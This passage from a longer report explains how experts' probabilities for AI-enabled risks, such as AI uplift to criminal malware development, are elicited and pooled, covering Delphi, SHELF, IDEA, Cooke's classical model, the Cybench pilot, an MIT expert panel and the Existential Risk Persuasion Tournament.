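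Analysts can calculate how large that probability would have to be to change the decision. A doctoral researcher quoted in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus recommends starting a risk assessment with such thresholds, since people care about the probability of doom mainly because of what they would do about it. If the top two rows are equally likely, restriction is better on average than monitoring once the $20 billion model has a probability above about 11%. An expert who says 20% and one who says 60% would then choose the same option, as with the cyber filter earlier.

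## How experts are asked for probabilities

The engineer Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines *expert elicitation* as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments" from experts about something uncertain in their own field, often as probability distributions. This is slower than collecting quick estimates. A modeller who needs the chance that a criminal group can write working malware could phone three security specialists and average their replies in an afternoon, but psychologists have found several ways such quick estimates go wrong.

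### Why quick estimates mislead

A number that people have just seen can pull their estimates towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. This effect is called *anchoring*. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. An expert on AI risk is more likely to see a colleague's guess or last year's figure than a random number. These contain some real information, so it is hard to tell how much of their influence is justified.

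People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called *availability*. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about five consonants that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of the 152, 105 thought most of the five were more common as the first letter, probably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Similarly, an expert questioned the week after a well-publicised AI attack will find it easy to imagine another. The attack is also evidence, so the expert should adjust the estimate, but probably by less than the headlines suggest.

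The ranges people give are usually too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students factual questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the answers. About 43% of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. Experts can make the same mistake. In a test in the 1970s, seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

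Bringing experts together can also cause errors, because they may conform to each other's opinions. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors agree on an obviously wrong answer. They gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time, while people who answered alone made almost no mistakes. Questions about AI are much harder than comparing lines, so an expert who disagrees with a famous colleague has more reason to give way.

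### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear regulator faced these problems in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of five nuclear plants. The study needed probabilities for outcomes that nobody had observed at full scale, such as how much pressure would build up if molten fuel sprayed into the containment building. Reviewers of a 1987 draft criticised its use of expert opinion, so the study team redid that part with a formal procedure.

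The team chose specialists from industry, universities, consultancies and national laboratories, and divided them into panels by subject. At a first meeting, the experts practised giving probabilities and heard the evidence on each question. They then did their own analyses, and could break each question into whatever parts they liked. At a second meeting, they presented their analyses to each other. Afterwards, an elicitation specialist and a technical specialist interviewed each expert separately and recorded their probabilities and reasons. The team averaged the resulting distributions with equal weights, which the next section examines.

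Meeting first let the experts learn from each other, and interviewing them privately afterwards protected them from pressure to agree. The procedure was expensive. The experts also had computer simulations and laboratory experiments to work from, whereas experts on AI-assisted crime usually have much less evidence, and the systems they are asked about change faster than reactors do.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

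Later procedures keep most of these steps but differ in how much the experts talk and in whether they have to agree.

*Delphi*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, so nobody knows which answers came from the most prominent experts. They then receive a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own over one or more further rounds. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, and some corrections by the researchers, they ranged from 167 to 360.

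This convergence may happen simply because people don't want to stand out, so it doesn't show that the final answers were any closer to the truth. But there is some evidence that Delphi improves accuracy. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that in 12 out of 16 studies, Delphi groups did better than the averaged answers of people who never interacted.

The Sheffield method, SHELF, brings a small group of experts together with a trained facilitator. The experts first read a dossier of evidence. Each then privately writes down a plausible range for the quantity, a median, and the values that divide the range into equally likely parts. The facilitator displays everyone's distributions, and the experts explain their differences. Finally, the group agrees on one distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion,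 so experts can give some weight to other people's arguments without all having to believe the final distribution themselves. SHELF depends heavily on the facilitator, since a confident speaker can still dominate this last step.

*IDEA* stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and answer it alone, then compare answers and discuss why they differ. Each expert then gives a second, private answer, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

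| | Contact between experts | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written feedback | A summary of the last round |
| SHELF | Guided discussion | One distribution agreed by the group |
| IDEA | Guided discussion between two private answers | A mathematical combination of the second answers |

For a quantity, IDEA has four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
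3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give their limits before their best guess so that the guess can't anchor the limits. Letting experts choose their own confidence level also seems to help, because people are bad at producing a range to match a set level such as 90%. In three studies of experts on disease and ecology, Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) found that 80% ranges from this method contained the truth about 68% of the time, which is still too low but much better than most results of this kind.

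Experts will state different levels of confidence, so the organisers stretch or shrink each range to a common level. The usual rule moves each limit in proportion:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

The highest value moves by the same rule in the opposite direction. Suppose an expert's best guess is that an attacker has a 40% chance of success, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value lies between 30% and 60%. For a target of 90% confidence, the distance from the best guess to each limit grows by half, and the range becomes 25% to 70%. The rule is only a convenience and can give impossible probabilities. An expert with the same best guess who was 50% confident in limits of 10% and 90% would get a range from −14% to 130%, which the organisers would have to cut back to between 0% and 100%.

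### Choosing and preparing the experts

Mark Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested experts on questions in their own fields and found that experience, publications and the regard of peers did not predict accuracy. This favours choosing a panel for its range of expertise over its members' status. A panel on AI-assisted crime might include people who investigate attacks, people who test AI models, and people who defend company networks, since few people know all three subjects well.

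Morgan (2014) argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that some topics have no experts with a basis for informed predictions. Someone may know a lot about how AI models work but have no special ability to predict how many criminals will use them. An invitation to experts that describes both topics as "AI risk" obscures this difference.

Each question also needs careful wording. Decision analysts use a *clairvoyance test*, which a question passes if someone who knew every future fact could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI make ransomware much worse by 2028?" fails the test. "How many American firms with fewer than 500 employees will pay a ransom in 2028?" comes closer, but it is still unclear whether a firm that pays twice counts once or twice.

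Practice questions with known answers can show experts how narrow their ranges are. Alpert and Raiffa gave students their scores on a first set of questions and explained the problem at length. The share of answers outside the students' 98% ranges then fell from 34% to 19%, which was still almost ten times the 2% it should have been. It is uncertain whether training on factual questions also improves forecasts about AI.

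Murray and colleagues give their experts simple exercises of this kind and bring in superforecasters to question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. They also tested whether a cybersecurity specialist would notice bad numbers when reviewing a scenario's baseline. They falsified three of his twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is some reassurance that reviewers don't approve numbers carelessly, but they tested only one reviewer, and subtler errors would have been harder to spot.

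### Asking about a model that doesn't exist yet

Murray and colleagues ask experts what value a risk factor would have if a given benchmark task were the hardest that an AI model could solve. They tie the question to a task rather than to a particular model because developers might replace the model before a panel had finished assessing it.

In this method, saying that a model "could solve" the chosen task means that it succeeds at that task, and at easier ones, more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at harder ones. The expert has to infer from this benchmark task what else the model can do. For example, a model that can reliably escape from a restricted programming environment can probably do other things that matter to an attacker. The expert also has to consider which defences would still work.

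Even when the task is clear, experts may make different assumptions about defences. If criminals have such a model, security firms probably have it too. One expert may picture criminals using future AI against today's defences, while another assumes that the defences have also improved. Their answers could differ greatly even if they agree about everything else, so the modeller has to specify the defences as well as the AI model.

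The number of questions also grows quickly. With 20 risk factors, five tasks and four questions about each combination of factor and task, an expert gives 400 answers in the first round and may revise them all in the second. Murray and colleagues keep the same experts throughout, because estimating one factor helps with the next, and let them work in their own time. They report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from each expert.

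### The Cybench pilot

The first trial of this approach was much shorter. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied one step of one scenario. In the scenario, a criminal group uses carefully targeted phishing messages to break into a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and then needs working malware. The experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed in creating and deploying the malware, assuming the group had full access to an AI model and had completed the earlier steps.

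The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles described earlier, and ranked them by how long the fastest human team took on each, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. The experts received a description of each task and a baseline estimate, from forecasters in another study, that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI.

The workshop ran online for two hours. The experts worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation kept apart. They had 15 minutes for each task and spent half of it reading and making a first estimate, five minutes on discussion, and the rest on a final estimate. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of them could not attend and two more left after the first hour. The researchers also discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

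The experts estimated that the best AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they put the chance between 40% and 65%. This second range is wide largely because the groups disagreed. The table gives the average final estimates for the four easier tasks, calculated from the individual answers in the paper's appendix.

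| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that puzzles are self-contained, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that using an AI model well is itself a rare skill. The bottom row shows that, if nothing else changed, annual damage in this scenario would be multiplied by 2.3 under Group A's estimate and by 1.3 under Group B's.

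Finding this disagreement was probably the pilot's most useful result. Measuring AI models more precisely on the same puzzles can't settle it, because the groups disagree about what the scores mean. The researchers agree and recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

The estimates depend on only a few experts. The appendix lists seven for the first two tasks and five for the next two, so Group B's 33% is the opinion of two people. Discussion may also have widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth task, their averages differed by 18 percentage points before discussion and 25 afterwards, mainly because one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, closer to the rest of that group. But on the first task, one member of Group B moved from 75% to 30% after discussion, which looks more like correcting a mistake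 than giving in to pressure.

Group A's estimate also fell between the second task and the third. This should not happen, because a model that can solve the harder task should also be able to solve the easier one. One expert explained that the third task was more tedious than creative and that the previous model could be more useful to an attacker. This expert had either stopped thinking of the tasks as increasing in difficulty or didn't accept the researchers' order. Asking experts for the whole curve at once would make such reversals easier to notice.

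Some participants reported the opposite problem of feeling they ought to raise their estimate every time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The 25% baseline may also have anchored the estimates. Two first estimates were 25.1% and 25.5%, which is far more precision than anyone's knowledge of malware could justify, and the participants had plainly added a little to the baseline. That is reasonable if the baseline is right, but if the true value is 10% or 50%, the error has spread to almost every answer.

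The participants asked what defences the company had, how skilled the criminals were, and how long the criminals had to succeed. The participants were also unsure whether the model had to solve a task once or consistently. The later method resolves this by requiring nine successes out of ten, and it has a longer timetable to address the shortage of time.

### A panel of 272

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts to rate 24 broad risks, from loss of privacy to weapons and cyberattacks, without dividing any of them into steps. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, used a Delphi procedure with three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts saw anonymous comments and histograms of each other's ratings before revising their own, and 214 completed all three rounds.

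For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming sensible, cost-effective measures. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks received at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. "Dangerous capabilities" had the highest chance, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With the additional measures, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%.

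"Catastrophic" here includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state, and a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms are very unequal, and that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm when rating the same risk. The financial scale also has no level between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had nowhere to put it. The $100 billion threshold may also be easier to reach than it sounds, because losses averaging just over $20 billion a year would pass it if an expert added them up over the five years.

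Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or cause harm that could kill millions of people. This omits the assumption that nobody takes additional measures, and it describes a category that includes purely financial disasters as if it were only about deaths. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own website, labels its charts as experts' average probabilities, but its list of main findings states that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability, which presents the experts' estimates as measurements.

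The statistic is a mean, so a few high answers can raise it substantially. If eight experts say 2% and two say 42%, the mean is 10%, although most of the panel thinks the risk is small. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and the means don't show this disagreement. The published interval for dangerous capabilities, 17% to 26%, doesn't show it either. It describes how much the mean might vary with a different sample of similar experts, most of whom could be wrong in the same direction.

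The experts may have overestimated the risk. Some panel members nominated themselves, and people worried about AI are more likely to volunteer. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, which are often the ones that concern them most. They were specialists in AI risk and did not need a record of accurate forecasts to take part. Saeri and colleagues raise all these points themselves, and mention forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournament questions concerned far larger disasters, with roughly 800 million deaths, so the gap between the two sets of estimates is weak evidence of which group is better calibrated.

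### Adding up the 18 risks

Probabilities from one panel should at least fit together. Suppose that each of the 18 risks has exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that all of them are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁸ = 1 − 0.15 = 0.85

Accepting the ratings and treating the risks as independent therefore implies an 85% probability of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030. Probably few of the experts believe this. Saeri and colleagues warn against the inference because they didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

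They are right that the risks are not independent. The categories overlap. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Some risks also cause others. The list includes a race between developers and the failure of governments to regulate AI, either of which would make most of the remaining 22 more likely.

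A shared cause can matter a lot. Suppose, as a made-up example, there is a 20% chance that AI advances much faster than governments can respond. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Otherwise, none of them ends in catastrophe. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, as before, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now only about 20%.

The ratings alone show only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21.5%, the chance of the most likely one, and 100%, which it could reach if the catastrophes rarely coincide. Even 21.5% is a high chance for the next five years, and anyone who finds it absurd has to reject at least one of the panel's averages. A total close to 21.5% would also mean that the 18 risks are largely the same few disasters. In that case, a government would be making a mistake if it treated them as 18 separate dangers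 and divided its budget between them.

The simplest remedy is to ask each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any cause, and show them what their separate ratings imply before they answer. Experts who see a conflict can change whichever number they trust less. This was difficult for a panel where most people rated only some of the risks, but it would be easy for a smaller one. The nine-expert panel on cyber attacks, covered in a later section, worked on a much narrower set of questions.

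### Elicitation is no substitute for evidence

Morgan supports elicitation, but warns in the abstract of his 2014 article that people may be tempted to see it as a cheap and easy alternative to serious research and analysis, when it is neither. He says that experts should work from the best evidence available, and that organisers should consult them only when that evidence will still be too weak by the time someone has to decide. He also lists repeated testing of the questions as one requirement of a good study.

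In AI, a survey is much cheaper than an experiment, and new models may arrive before the experiment ends, as Anthropic found with its biology trial, so waiting for a trial isn't always sensible. But the two groups in the Cybench pilot disagreed about whether AI models that do well on puzzles also help people build working malware, and an experiment could help to settle that. Surveying another twenty experts would give a more precise average of the two opinions without showing which is right.

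## How answers from several experts are combined

A panel usually gives the modeller several answers to each question, which the modeller must combine into one estimate. This is called *pooling*. The choice of pooling rule can double the estimate, or change it two-hundredfold when the experts disagree widely.

### Averaging 1% and 20%

If one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, the *arithmetic mean* is 10.5%. A modeller who uses it treats the two experts as equally likely to be the one who is right.

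The *geometric mean of odds* is lower. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so the experts' odds are 1/99 and 1/4. The modeller multiplies the odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back to a probability:

√(1/99 × 1/4) = 0.0503, and 0.0503 / 1.0503 = 4.8%

The geometric mean of odds treats the experts' answers as noisy estimates of the same quantity, with errors that multiply the odds. It is very sensitive to low answers. Suppose one expert answers 1% and another answers 20%. The arithmetic mean is 10.5%, and the geometric mean of odds corresponds to a probability of 4.8%. If the first expert's answer fell to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would fall only to 10%, but the probability from the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.05%.

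The *median* is the middle answer. With two experts it equals the arithmetic mean, but a third expert can move it a long way.

| Pooling rule | Experts at 1% and 20% | Experts at 1%, 2% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| Median | 10.5% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.8% | 3.6% |

If the median of three experts' answers is 2%, it stays at 2% even if the highest answer rises from 20% to 90%. This protects the result from one careless answer, but it also limits the influence of an expert who knows something the others don't.

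Geometric pooling gives the same result whether experts take account of new evidence before or after the modeller pools their answers (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). The arithmetic mean is more convenient for adding up scenarios. If experts estimate the probabilities of several catastrophes that can't happen together, the arithmetic means for each catastrophe add up to the mean for the total, which isn't generally true of geometric means.

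All three rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, which can be wrong if the experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each finds an independent clue that raises their estimate to 10%. Each clue multiplies the odds by 11, so someone who knew both should estimate about 55%, but any average of the two answers is 10%. Letting experts share their evidence before they give final answers reduces this problem.

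The choice of rule matters when the threshold for acting lies between the pooled probabilities. A safeguard that costs $80 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 8%. For the first two experts, the arithmetic mean is above 8% and the geometric mean of odds isn't, so the two rules lead to different decisions. They would lead to the same decision if the safeguard cost $30 million, when it would be worth buying, or $150 million, when it wouldn't. For the reason given earlier, a decision-maker who can't tell which expert is right should use the arithmetic mean.

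### Keeping each expert's distribution

A range gives more information than a single number, but careless pooling can lose it. Suppose one expert is 90% confident that an attack step succeeds between 10% and 20% of the time, and another is 90% confident that it succeeds between 60% and 80% of the time. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 35% to 50%, which both experts consider very unlikely. A *mixture* instead averages the two probability curves. The resulting curve has two peaks, and its 90% range runs from just over 10% to just under 80%.

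Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is popular because it is easy. Colson and Cooke reviewed the method's results in 33 studies, and in 18 of them statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the pooled ranges were well calibrated. They attribute this to the method's tendency to produce overconfident ranges.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a modeller can form a mixture by picking an expert at random for each run. Murray and colleagues keep to one expert within each run, which matters because the factors multiply. If one expert gives each of three steps a 10% chance and another gives each step 50%, their totals are 0.1% and 12.5%, and the mean is 6.3%. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 30% per step and a total of only 2.7%.

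### Cooke's classical model

The 1990 reactor study used a mixture with equal weights. Equal weights spare the organisers from judging which experts are better, but they give an overconfident expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the *classical model*, which bases the weights on a test.

Besides the questions of interest, experts answer around ten *calibration questions* from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organisers know them or will find them out later. For each question, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, another with a 50% chance, and a third with a 95% chance. These values create four bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert would find 5% of the true values in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest.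 The *calibration score* measures how far the expert's results depart from this pattern:

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in bin i, and pᵢ is the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

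An expert could get a good calibration score just by giving very wide ranges, so an *information score* rewards narrow ones:

information score = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the question's full range that lies in bin i. The full range covers every expert's values and the true answer, plus a small margin. The organisers measure the range on a logarithmic scale for quantities that span several orders of magnitude.

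In a made-up example with a range from 0 to 100, a cautious expert gives the values 20, 50 and 80 for every question, and a confident expert gives 40, 50 and 60. The true values are spread evenly above and below 50.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values outside the 90% range | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
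| Product of the two scores | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

The confident expert is five times as informative but gets almost no weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score, and experts below it get no weight. Analysts usually choose the minimum that gives the pooled distribution itself the best score. With this cut-off, experts get the most weight in the long run by stating what they believe.

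### Whether performance weights work

Panels contain experts who deserve less weight. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were well calibrated.

In the 2017 paper, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies. That test favoured performance weights, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the results. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be about 0.1%.

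Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower distributions. On the unseen questions, it gave about twice as much information as equal weighting, but its calibration score was about a quarter lower. Someone mainly worried about overconfidence about catastrophes could reasonably prefer equal weights.

Critics have found weaker results for performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time from 14 earlier studies, recalculated the weights, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage with the same approach in 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended it to 40.

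Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time biases the test. They imagine two experts who put the chance that a coin lands heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight. But removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the pooled forecast for the removed toss gives tails only a 32% chance.

This is a fair objection to Clemen's method, but Cooke is defending his own invention. The result also depends somewhat on how the questions are divided. When Colson and Cooke averaged over training sets of every size, performance weights did better in 23 studies instead of 26. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier tried every split in 62 studies and found that performance weights did better in 45.

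Performance weighting also works better when at least one expert is well calibrated. It beat equal weighting by an average of 54% on the combined score in studies whose best expert passed a standard calibration test, but by only 14% in studies where even the best expert failed.

### Test questions for AI risk

A useful test question resembles the real one, has an answer the experts can't look up, and can be settled soon. For the steps of a cyber attack, a security firm could ask what share of the break-ins in its unpublished records spread beyond the first computer. For AI capabilities, experts could predict a new model's benchmark score before the developer releases it. They could also predict the results of a finished but unpublished uplift study, much as biosecurity experts forecast AI performance on a virology test (covered in a later section).

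Some regular surveys already include suitable questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks the same experts and superforecasters for predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the questions have included near-term progress on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete.

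One set of test questions won't suit a whole risk model, because the model's factors require different kinds of expertise, and each kind needs its own test. No test question is very similar to estimating the chance of a global catastrophe, so the earlier doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over remains.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Selecting superforecasters is an extreme case of performance weighting. Colson and Cooke point out that the project that identified them effectively gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. It chose them for their accuracy on current events, so it was unclear how they would compare with specialists on AI risk.

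The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. They discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers offered prizes for good written arguments.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecasters, so the tournament used *reciprocal scoring* for its long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best earned higher scores. This method rewards participants for knowing what others think, and those who do may or may not also be good at predicting the future.

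Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The two sides differed even more, in relative terms, on the probability of extinction by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

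### Why the two groups stayed apart

Different expectations about how soon advanced AI will arrive account for only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

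Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Selection probably contributed too. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern. Some participants also complained about the format, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details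 of the question.

The institute's follow-up, the adversarial collaboration described earlier, addressed some of these complaints. Its 22 participants, half of them sceptical and half concerned, had video calls as well as written discussions over eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing public and political attention to AI risk rather than to the discussions.

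The sceptics and the concerned group could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

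The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. Each side applied its own starting point to the same facts, and more evidence about current AI models did little to decide between them. The groups' estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% and 40%.

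### Who was right about AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
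| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of these four results alone favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are closer to a single test because unexpectedly fast progress lies behind all four. That progress surprised the experts too, though to a lesser extent.

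Across all the questions with answers, including those on climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Weighting people by their accuracy on the early questions would therefore not settle who is right about extinction.

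Participants in an AI tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus made similar mistakes. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. A forecaster's underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore a poor reason to raise all their AI forecasts.

AI researchers have moved their predictions of AGI to earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a median date of 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The researchers may have been learning from events, or they may have been repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

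LEAP follows the same people over time, which makes it easier to tell whether forecasters have changed their minds. In June 2026 its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do, but LEAP's members are not the tournament's, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress, based on recent benchmark results.

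### When to report two numbers

Pooling works well when experts make different mistakes. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because some people's errors offset other people's. Errors shared by a whole camp don't cancel out, even if the camp has many members.

The pooled figure also depends on who is on the panel. If every AI expert gave the group's median of 12% for a catastrophe by 2100, and every superforecaster gave 2.13%, a panel with equal numbers of each would have an arithmetic mean of 7.1%. With three experts for every superforecaster, the mean would be 9.5%, and with the proportions reversed, 4.6%. These differences would come only from the panel's makeup, but a newspaper could report any of the three figures as what forecasters believe.

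*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A report that gives only the average expert's forecast and range leaves out the disagreement. A mixture of the experts' distributions includes it, but the mixture's mean alone does not show it.

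Reporting each camp separately is most useful when the answers form clusters, discussion hasn't brought them together, and the experts in each cluster give similar reasons. The modeller can then run the risk model once for each camp. If the runs favour different safeguards, pooling the answers into one number would make the decision depend on the choice of weights, which decision-makers should at least be able to see.

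The tournament's participants agreed more about what to do than about the risk. Hadshar and the institute compared how the two groups would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, and both groups gave the largest share to reducing risks from AI.

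## Language models as stand-ins for experts

SaferAI's panel of nine experts gave estimates for a single ransomware scenario. That took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, according to the organisation's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Murray and colleagues had to approach 43 people to find the nine. For the other eight scenarios, they put the questions they had asked the experts to a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

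In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later asked simulated panels the same ransomware questions. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with one language model and $76 with another. At those prices, a modeller could redo every estimate whenever a developer released a new AI system, if the answers were good enough to use.

### How a simulated panel works

Murray and colleagues wrote five profiles of cybersecurity specialists for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to imitate. One is a "red team operator", who attacks companies' networks at their request and cares most about what works in practice.

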